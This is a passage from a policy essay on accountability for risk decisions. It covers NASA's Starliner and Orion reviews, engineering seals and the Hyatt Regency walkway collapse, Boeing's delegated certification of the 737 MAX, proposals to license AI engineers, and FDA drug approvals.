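NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. The investigators interviewed 66 people. Some felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared opposing the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill", and another remembered yelling. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one settled the matter. Technical teams also complained that they had too little time to study the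 data, which made the meetings unproductive.

A flight readiness review avoids some of this, because people know when the decision will come and who will make it. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought the agency could have cleared up the confusion about who had authority by declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after docking.

The more cautious side eventually won, and NASA sent Starliner back empty in September 2024. It landed safely, but a thruster in the crew module failed on the way down, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. The investigators concluded that if that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died.

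The investigators blamed several habits that began long before the flight. NASA wanted two companies able to carry its astronauts, and accepted more risk to keep Boeing as the second. Launch dates also kept slipping a little at a time, so that over a five-year period the programme spent 41 months supposedly within six months of a launch. In those conditions, engineers who raise a difficult question that takes time to answer will seem to be holding up an imminent flight.

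### Orion's heat shield

NASA had another known fault to consider before Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. The Orion capsule had returned from the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 with pieces missing from its heat shield, because gas had built up inside the shield's material, Avcoat, and cracked it. The shield already fitted for Artemis II was even less permeable to gas, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, because NASA had wanted the bonds holding it on to be easier to test. Replacing the shield would have meant a long delay.

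In December 2024 NASA decided to keep Orion's heat shield and change the capsule's return path. Berger (2026) reports in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that a steeper descent would cut the time under heating from 14 minutes to 8. Engineers also ran what they called "what if we're wrong" tests. They heated the structure behind the shield for up to ten minutes to simulate the loss of large parts of the shield, and found that the structure would hold and keep the crew safe.

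These tests helped persuade some sceptics. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had followed the official review of the shield, said in late 2025 that he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. He changed his mind after NASA's engineers went through their work with him in January 2026. He still called it "a deviant heat shield" when he spoke to CNN, but he thought NASA understood the problem.

Camarda attended the same meeting and was not persuaded. He argued that NASA's main analytical tool could predict where cracks might begin, but not whether pieces would break off. NASA blamed most of the damage on the capsule's long skip through the upper atmosphere, but Camarda pointed to a chart showing that 40 to 45% of the larger pieces had come off in the first four minutes of heating. He concluded that a new route would help little.

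Everyone at NASA's flight readiness review in March 2026 voted to go ahead with the launch. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the astronauts listened in and that officials left "quiet time" for dissent, which nobody used. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, would not give a probability of losing the crew because such figures involve so much guesswork. That was reasonable for a rocket that had flown once, but without a figure, outsiders couldn't tell how much risk NASA had accepted or compare it with a limit.

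Artemis II took off on 1 April and splashed down on 10 April. NASA (2026) soon reported that the heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I. In October, NASA published a detailed analysis showing 9 damaged areas, against 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*). NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected.

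This is much stronger evidence than a safe landing alone. NASA had predicted that the new route would reduce the damage. Camarda had predicted that it would do little, and he seems to have been wrong about that. The flight does not resolve his complaint that NASA couldn't predict when pieces would break off. It also can't show how the agency would have treated him if he had been right.

### When dissent counts

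Discovery launched despite the no-go votes from O'Connor and Scolese, but their votes affected how NASA made the decision. O'Connor said he had voted no-go to make sure the decision was made at the highest level. The votes also obliged Griffin to defend his reasoning in public. If foam had destroyed the shuttle, investigators would have known who had been warned and what the warnings were.

A dissent loses most of this value if the dissenter withdraws it before signing. Managers at Thiokol overrode their engineers in half an hour on the night before Challenger's launch, but the pressure can be much gentler. Camarda says the leader of the independent team reviewing Orion's heat shield told its members early on that they would all have to agree on the report. One member who had said he would not fly on Artemis II later changed his mind. The evidence may have convinced him, as it convinced Olivas.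 But when a team has to be unanimous, outsiders can't tell whether its members were persuaded or pressured, and NASA blacked out much of this team's report. Silence at a poll is also ambiguous. Dan Rasky, a heat shield expert at NASA, criticised Orion's shield on television only after he had retired.

Dissent can also come too late, or come in time but lack evidence. According to Camarda, engineers formally objected when NASA changed how it made the shield after a 2014 test flight, and managers dismissed the objection. Nobody had yet flown the new version, so the engineers had little evidence. By January 2026 there was plenty, but Orion was already on top of its rocket. The new administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened that month's meeting by announcing that he accepted the decision to fly. Berger describes Camarda arguing with the presenters throughout and finally thanking NASA for letting him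 have his say. Camarda complains that he could not present his own case, and Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* reports that he was still "outraged". The two accounts agree that NASA had decided to fly before the discussion began.

People who agree with a decision may know even less about it than those who object. Camarda had one day to read hundreds of pages of technical material before that meeting, and he says the independent team had no money to run its own tests. Most members of a flight readiness board are in a similar position on most subjects, so an engine expert who votes to launch is largely trusting someone else's account of the foam.

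NASA has each technical authority consult other specialists and present the engineering community's view instead of a personal one. When their direction is binding, technical authorities must also settle any differences among themselves before giving it. This gives the project manager a clear answer, but it could keep a lone engineer's doubt from reaching the person accepting the risk. NASA could reduce that danger by attaching minority views to the answer and by having each signer of the flight certificate list the analyses they personally checked.

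## The engineer's seal and delegated certification

NASA's technical authorities can object to a launch, but NASA still pays their salaries. A licensed engineer also answers to a state board, which has no stake in the project and can take away the right to practise. In the United States, licensed engineers mark their final drawings and calculations with a seal that carries their name and licence number. In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer's own employees certify much of a new aircraft on the government's behalf.

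### What an engineer certifies

The state licensing boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which drafts model legislation for states to adopt. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), engineers who seal a document certify that they did the work or were in "responsible charge" of it. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. An engineer can claim it only if:

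- the client brought the work to the engineer or the engineer's firm,
- the engineer supervised the work and contributed to it before it was finished,
- the engineer reviewed the final version,
- the engineer had the authority to change that version, and made any changes it needed.

These conditions rule out stamping a stranger's finished design for a fee. The work must also be within the engineer's competence and meet accepted standards, which the New Jersey Administrative Code defines as those in place when the engineer applied the seal. The Idaho Administrative Code requires the care, skill and diligence that others in the profession ordinarily exercise in similar circumstances, which lawyers call the standard of care. An engineer whose bridge collapses has not necessarily breached this standard, because a competent colleague might have designed it the same way.

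An engineer who seals a drawing takes personal responsibility for a judgement, but accepts a risk only indirectly. The local building code largely determines how much risk of collapse is tolerable, mostly by requiring safety factors, and the engineer vouches that the design complies. Unlike a Pentagon acquisition executive, a structural engineer has no power to accept a high risk for the sake of the project, and may not seal a substandard beam to meet a deadline.

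### From Wyoming to Texas

Wyoming passed the first American licensing law in 1907, after its state engineer complained that untrained people were signing the maps in applications for water rights. On 18 March 1937, natural gas exploded beneath a school in New London, Texas, and killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers. The school had saved money by tapping a line of waste gas from the surrounding oilfield. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it leaking. Within months Texas required companies to add an odour to gas and began to license engineers. By 1950 every state had a licensing law.

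Applicants must normally have an engineering degree and four years of experience and pass two exams, one on fundamentals and one on practice in their own field. Anyone may complain to the board about a licensed engineer, and the board can reprimand, fine or suspend the engineer or revoke the licence.

Licensed engineers also have a duty that most employees lack. NCEES's rules require them to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgement and this endangers the public. Unlike a dissenter at NASA, they may therefore have to take the matter outside the organisation, for example to a building inspector.

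### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Three walkways hung from the roof on steel rods across the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. On the evening of 17 July 1981, these two walkways fell while at least 1,500 people were in the lobby. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

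GCE International was responsible for the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. Their design had six long rods, each running from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one. On each rod, a nut under each walkway supported only that walkway.

The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making the longer rods originally designed and proposed two sets of shorter ones, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The change was like going from two people holding the same rope to one person holding it while the other clings to their ankles. The rope bears the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

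The weak point was the connection where each rod passed through a steel beam under the walkway. In the original design, each connection carried half the load of one span. National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) put a typical span's weight at 16,500 pounds and the crowd it had to allow for at 24,100 pounds:

(16,500 + 24,100) ÷ 2 = 20,300 pounds

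With the shorter rods, each fourth-floor connection also had to carry its share of the walkway below, which brought its load to about 40,700 pounds. The building code at the time required each connection to be at least 1.67 times as strong as its design load.

| Thousands of pounds per connection | Long rods (as designed) | Short rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength the code required | 33.9 | 68 |
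| Actual strength, on average | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Heaviest load on the night | 11.5 | 21.4 |

Even the original design had only about 60% of the required strength, although it would have held that night. The connections as built had only 27%. The court's opinion gives 31%, but that is the Bureau's figure for the heaviest load that night as a share of the required strength. The walkways' own weight put 18,900 pounds on the most heavily loaded connection, which left almost no capacity for people. The Bureau estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways.

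Duncan and Gillum had several chances to catch the error. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but his drawings made them look finished and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed GCE had designed them. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, GCE approved the shorter rods on condition that Havens submit a formal request for the change, which Havens never did. When a GCE technician asked about the rods, Duncan said the new arrangement was "basically the same". He also assured an architect that it was sound without doing the necessary calculations.

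The last chance came when the lobby's roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The hotel's owner paid GCE extra to review the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to check every connection himself. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the steel in the roof.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both men guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum then also gave up his registration in a settlement with the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988).

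Gillum argued that he had no authority over Havens' employees and so could not be responsible for their drawings. People should not have to answer for what they can't control, but his firm had the power to reject those drawings and had approved them. Missouri law also made an engineer who sealed any of the plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, which Gillum had not done.

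The court held that both men deserved discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". The third walkway, which stayed up, had a high probability of failing at some point in the building's life. But the board acted only after 114 people had died, and it would probably never have examined the drawings if the walkways had stood.

### The industrial exemption

Havens' staff could design steel connections without a licence because Missouri exempts manufacturers' full-time employees when they do engineering work on their employer's products. Every state except Oklahoma and Arkansas has a similar exemption, according to the engineer Stuart Walesh in Machine Design's *Getting Rid of Engineering Licensing-Exemption Law* (2022). As a result, the great majority of practising American engineers have no licence, Design World reports. NCEES's model law has no such exemption, but states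 don't have to follow it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants to abolish these exemptions. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) argues that someone in each chain of decisions should have a duty to safety "that overrides all other considerations". The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), supports the exemption but said it would reconsider if most boards made it easier for licensed engineers to work across state lines.

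A better argument for the licensing exemption than avoiding paperwork is that manufacturers can test their products more thoroughly than builders can. A carmaker can crash dozens of prototypes before it sells a million cars, whereas nobody loads a new hotel until it breaks. The carmaker also has to pay for defects and recalls. But tests reveal only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and an unlicensed engineer whose manager ignores a bad result usually has no professional duty to tell anyone outside the company.

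### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers benefit from the exemption, but the FAA must approve each new design. It has too few engineers to check everything, so Congress allows it to appoint outsiders to make findings on its behalf. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to run a unit of such engineers, which grew to about 1,500 people. Boeing chose the members, and they reported to Boeing's managers.

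When one of these engineers finds that a part complies with a regulation, the finding counts as the FAA's own. Like a seal, it certifies that the design meets a standard. The engineer, however, acts for the regulator but is paid by the company that wants the approval, and doesn't need a licence that an independent board could revoke.

According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. Such delegation was not unusual, and it can be reasonable for routine parts, which a manufacturer's engineers often know better than the regulator.

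The MCAS software that Boeing added to the MAX was not routine. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. A faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators found that the FAA had approved a system it did not properly understand. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system. In 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of this. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would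 respond within four seconds. The FAA did not know about this test, although some of the Boeing employees who acted on its behalf did.

The committee also published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with delegated authority who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

Walesh argues that licensed engineers in responsible charge could well have prevented the crashes. This seems optimistic. Boeing already had engineers with formal duties to the regulator, and at the Hyatt two licensed engineers approved a walkway that could barely hold itself up. Licensing would, however, have given Boeing's engineers a duty to speak up outside the company and something of their own to lose if they kept quiet. (Whether personal accountability of this kind changes what people do is a separate question,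 taken up later.)

Congress kept delegation but strengthened the FAA's control over it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each engineer a company selects for this work. Managers who interfere with these engineers face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical features, it must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

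The law has not ended the pressure. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

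The FAA nevertheless restored some of Boeing's powers that year. In May it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. From the end of September, Boeing's employees could again issue final airworthiness certificates for some new MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had stopped them from doing this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Alternating is a sensible way to test delegation, because the FAA can compare what the two groups find on similar aircraft.

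### An examination that few people took

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) later agreed to develop a national exam after ten licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the Texas board and two bodies from the electrical engineering institute IEEE helped write the exam, and candidates first took it in 2013.

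NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings. When NCEES announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last, it said that only 19 people had registered in April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and this one fell below that threshold.

The low turnout mainly shows that programmers will not go to the trouble of getting a licence voluntarily. It is weak evidence about whether licensing would make software safer. The industrial exemption let most software engineers work without a licence, and few employers asked for one. Candidates also needed years of suitable experience, in a field with hardly any licensed engineers to supervise them.

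Some computer scientists opposed the idea on its merits. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for the field, concluded in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve software's quality problems. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose account of missile safety appears in the first section, also argued against it in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). One difficulty was that the general engineering examination covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which most programmers never study. Leveson opposed licensing even though she had spent years investigating deaths caused by software.

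### Licensing the people who build AI

Most proposals to license AI concern companies or models, including the one Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate in 2023. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing individual engineers instead. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write technical standards and discipline its own members. She argues that this would move control over design from companies to people with a duty to the public, and would prevent harm before a product exists. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, has also called for people in high-stakes AI jobs to be registered professionals who meet independent standards.

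The main objection is the one the Association for Computing Machinery raised about software. An engineer's seal is useful because other engineers can check the work against an accepted standard. Anyone with structural training could have found Duncan's mistake with a few minutes of hand calculation. No comparable calculation shows that an AI model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, or that it will behave in use as it did in tests. If the standard of care is whatever competent colleagues ordinarily do, an engineer in a field with poor methods could meet it and still release something dangerous.

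Sharma answers that a licensed profession would develop better standards. That may be right, but developing those standards would take years, and the established companies would employ most of the people who wrote them. Licensing would also make it harder for newcomers to enter the field, including independent researchers who find faults in other people's models.

Hundreds of people may work on one AI model, but this is a smaller obstacle to individual sign-off than it seems, because NCEES already lets several engineers seal one document if each states which part they are responsible for. An AI developer could similarly make one person responsible for the tests of biological risk and another for the system that monitors users. Someone would still have to be responsible for the whole, because dividing the work can leave gaps. In the fatal Hyatt collapse, two firms each thought the other had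 designed the connection that failed.

A state that wanted to try this would also have to narrow its industrial exemption, or AI companies could probably ignore the licence as software companies did. The state might do better to start with the duty to notify an outside authority when a manager overrules a safety judgement. A legislature could impose that duty on AI developers' senior safety staff without first agreeing on an examination.

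## Weighing benefits against risks in drug and device approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell. In a benefit-risk determination, its officials judge whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its known risks. Both usually fall on the same patients, so a serious risk can be acceptable if the benefit is larger. For example, the FDA approves toxic chemotherapy because the cancer would do patients more harm. An engineer, by contrast, may not approve a weak beam on the grounds that the building will be especially useful.

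### What the FDA weighs

American law requires a company to show by "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. It also requires the drug to be safe, but every drug can harm somebody, so the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. In 2012 Congress told the agency to structure this judgement. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the resulting framework, in which reviewers consider four subjects:

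- the condition, including how severe it is and what it does to patients,
- the current treatments and how well they meet patients' needs,
- the drug's benefit, including its size, how long it lasts and who gets it,
- the drug's risks, and how well doctors could manage them.

For each of the four subjects, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then combine all four into an overall judgement. The framework has no formula and no upper limit on risk. The FDA will tolerate more danger and uncertainty in a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment than in a preventive medicine for healthy people.

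A drug with a serious risk can still be approved. The company might limit it to patients who benefit more from it, or find that a lower dose works nearly as well. It also helps if patients can tell early whether the drug is working, because those who get no benefit can stop taking it.

The agency judges a drug for the whole group of intended patients. It will refuse one that would do more harm than good overall if nobody can identify in advance the few who would benefit, even if some patients would gladly take the risk.

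For devices, the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) has reviewers assess the type, size, probability and duration of each benefit, and the severity, probability and duration of each harm. For a diagnostic test, they count the harm from wrong results. They also consider how certain the evidence is, what alternatives exist, and how much risk patients say they would accept. The agency regards a risk as unreasonable if no group of reasonable patients would accept it for the probable benefit.

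The FDA gives the hypothetical example of an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have tried every other treatment. About 75% of them would benefit substantially, but 1% would die from the surgery, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond a year. The agency says it would probably approve the implant, with specially trained surgeons performing the surgery. The 1% risk of death is ten times the yearly limit that Britain's safety regulator sets for workers.

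Manufacturers also make this judgement themselves, usually under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition (ISO, 2019) places benefit-risk analysis after the steps for controlling a risk and evaluating what remains. According to Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a guide for manufacturers, the analysis applies when a residual risk exceeds the company's own criteria and further reduction is not practicable. Under this order, a company can't use a device's benefits to justify leaving out a practicable safeguard. The standard then requires the manufacturer to evaluate all the residual risks together.

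### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, is an infusion for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004. The companies withdrew it three months later, after two patients in a trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection. One of them had died, according to the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*. Investigators then found a third case in a trial for Crohn's disease (Pharmacy Times, 2007).

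Researchers examined about 3,100 people who had taken the drug for an average of 18 months and found no cases beyond the three already known. That is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

The benefit was much better established. Apatoff, in *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, summarises two trials with more than 2,000 patients over two years. In the one that compared the drug with a placebo, patients on natalizumab had 0.23 relapses a year and the others had 0.73. Disability worsened in 17% of the first group and 29% of the second. For 1,000 patients treated for two years, that means:

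(0.73 − 0.23) × 2 × 1,000 = 1,000 fewer relapses

(0.29 − 0.17) × 1,000 = 120 fewer people with worsening disability

Against this, doctors could expect about one case of PML, or three at the top of the plausible range. Two of the first three patients who developed PML died.

Comparing natalizumab with a placebo overstates its benefit, because patients could take other drugs. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that natalizumab was about twice as effective as those drugs at preventing relapses. On that basis, switching 1,000 patients to it would prevent about 500 relapses in two years. That benefit still seems to justify the risk for someone whose current drug isn't working, but not for someone doing well on a safer drug.

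The FDA's advisers voted unanimously in March 2006 to let natalizumab return, and the agency agreed that June. The drug was mainly for patients who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. They were to take it alone, because the two cases in the multiple sclerosis trial had occurred in people who also took interferon. Under the TOUCH programme, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug. Each patient had to enrol, discuss the risk with a doctor and sign a form acknowledging it, and doctors had to report periodically on their patients.

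Some neurologists doubted beforehand that a registry would be independent, since the industry would probably run it, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval Tysabri*. Russell Katz, who led the FDA's neurology division, later ended a summary of TOUCH in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* with the question "Does it really help?" A checklist can't prevent an infection that nobody can predict, but the programme did supply continuous data on how often PML occurred, which the FDA used to update the label.

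PML comes from the JC virus, which many people carry without symptoms. In 2012 the FDA approved a blood test for antibodies to it. Slides published by the National Academies give the risk for people who test positive, per 1,000 patients:

| Months of treatment | Never took immunosuppressants | Took immunosuppressants before |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | Less than 1 | 1 |
| 25–48 | 3 | 13 |
| 49–72 | 7 | 9 |

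Researchers put the risk at about 0.1 per 1,000 or less for people who tested negative. The highest risk was more than 100 times the lowest, so the 2006 average described few patients well. Patients in the lowest group could take natalizumab with little worry about PML, but those facing a risk of 13 in 1,000 had good reason to stop after two years.

Doctors had recorded 401 cases by September 2013. Several oral drugs had also become available by then, so fewer people needed to take the risk. Whether a drug's risk is worth accepting can change as other treatments become available, even if nothing about the drug has changed.

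### When the reviewers say no

The director of one of the FDA's drug offices normally approves a drug after consulting the scientists who reviewed the data (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*). A more senior official can overrule that decision. In three well-known cases, the main question was whether the drug worked, and the FDA used "accelerated approval" at some stage in each. This procedure lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease because the drug changes a measure, such as a protein level, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do better.

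Sarepta's drug eteplirsen treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. The main trial had only 12 boys. In a later one, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. FDA reviewers thought this was too little to matter, and most of the agency's outside advisers were also unconvinced. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen anyway in September 2016. She argued that even a small increase was reasonably likely to help, and that the law allows flexibility for rare, fatal diseases.

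Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have decided, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA published the full record of the dispute, including an internal board's account of Woodcock saying that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". A company's need for investors is a poor reason to think its drug works, and outsiders might never have known that it came up if the FDA hadn't published the record. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. Sarepta was supposed to report on a confirmatory trial by 2021 but didn't begin it until 2020.

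The FDA's statisticians objected to aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. After analysing more data, it reported that a high dose had slowed decline by 22% in one trial, but the drug had no benefit in the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven voting advisers rejected the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, often without symptoms.

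Billy Dunn, who headed the neuroscience office, granted accelerated approval in June 2021, with his superiors' support. He reasoned that aducanumab clears amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to slow the disease. The FDA had not asked its advisers to consider approval on that ground, and three of them resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then declined to pay for the drug outside trials. Biogen abandoned the drug and its confirmatory trial in January 2024, so nobody will now find out whether it slows decline. Later drugs that clear amyloid did slow decline modestly, which gives Dunn's reasoning some support.

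Sarepta's Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his reviewers and granted it accelerated approval for boys aged four and five. That autumn the confirmatory trial missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points better than the others on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Marks's staff opposed a wider approval, but in June 2024 he overruled them again in a signed memo, because boys on Elevidys had done better on secondary measures such as how quickly they could stand up. He gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

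Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta. In July, after a man died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later to pause shipments. Shipments for patients who could walk resumed within about a week. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk, added its most prominent type of warning about liver failure, and required a further safety study. By July 2026 Sarepta had a new chief executive and Elevidys sales were declining, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

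The trial that missed its goal had included only boys who could walk, so the evidence of benefit was weakest for the group that Marks had added in 2024. Both boys who died belonged to that group, though their deaths do not prove the reviewers right about whether Elevidys works.

### Conditions after approval

An approval usually comes with obligations. The label states who should take the drug and warns of its dangers, but American doctors may legally ignore much of it. Restricted distribution, as with natalizumab, is harder to get around because a pharmacy can't supply a patient who hasn't enrolled. The FDA can also require further studies, and it sometimes approves devices of uncertain effectiveness on condition that the company collects more data.

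Companies often meet these obligations late. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry, since the trial can only confirm the approval or lead to its loss. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo if their doctor can already prescribe the drug.

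The results are mixed even when the trials finish. Harvard researchers followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were undecided.

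Withdrawing a drug against its maker's wishes can take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, but in 2019 a large trial found no benefit. The manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 simplified the withdrawal procedure and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval. The second change will probably do more good, because it applies while the company is still seeking approval.

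### Who signs a fast approval?

In June 2025 the FDA announced "national priority vouchers", which promised some companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Perrone reported that a committee of senior officials voted on these approvals and that the staff reviewers had no vote. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign because he doubted that the programme was legal. Responsibility for signing passed to Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, who also declined after looking into the legal implications. Mallika Mundkur, a deputy chief medical officer, then took on the responsibility.

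The signature requirement partly worked as intended here. Both officials had to ask whether they had the authority to approve these drugs, and whoever signs can face investigations or lawsuits if a drug turns out to be dangerous. But the agency could look for a more willing signer. NASA's rule that the technical authorities must confirm the signer's authority would have made that harder.

The FDA describes the programme differently. In a letter quoted by Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026), it said that career scientists analyse each application first and that the committee's recommendation is not binding. McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026) reports that the relevant FDA centre makes the final decision. But BioSpace's *FDA's New Voucher Program Hints at Broader Policy Agenda Making Many Uncomfortable* notes that the directors of the two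 main centres sit on the committee, so the people advising and the people deciding overlap. The commissioner chairs the committee without voting on approvals, and many members report directly to the commissioner, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026). A junior reviewer's doubts could easily be overlooked in such a group.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) warned that companies could also sue over unequal treatment, for instance if a competitor got a voucher and they did not.

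By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again in charge of review timelines, but the health department insists the programme continues. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that at the start of December the department named Brenner, who had refused to sign, as the FDA's next acting commissioner.

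The FDA has also wavered on publishing its rejection letters. For years it released reviewers' reports on the drugs it approved but kept most rejection letters secret, so a company could describe a rejection to investors in its own words. In July 2025 it published more than 200 old letters, and it later promised to release new ones promptly. It now appears to have paused these disclosures, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Without the letters, outsiders can't easily check whether the agency treats similar drugs alike.

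### What other industries could copy

Any organisation could fairly easily imitate the FDA's paperwork by naming the person who decided, publishing that person's reasons, and attaching the objections of staff who disagreed. Commercial secrets are a weak excuse for not doing so, since drug companies have many secrets too, and the FDA removes them before publication. NASA, by contrast, blacked out much of the independent report on Orion's heat shield.

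The evidence is much harder to reproduce. Drug reviewers can compare hundreds of treated patients with hundreds of similar untreated ones, but NASA can't fly 600 capsules with one heat shield and 600 with another. Even a good trial can miss a rare danger. In the placebo trial of natalizumab, 627 people received the drug and none developed PML. If the risk was 1 in 1,000, there was a 53% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size.

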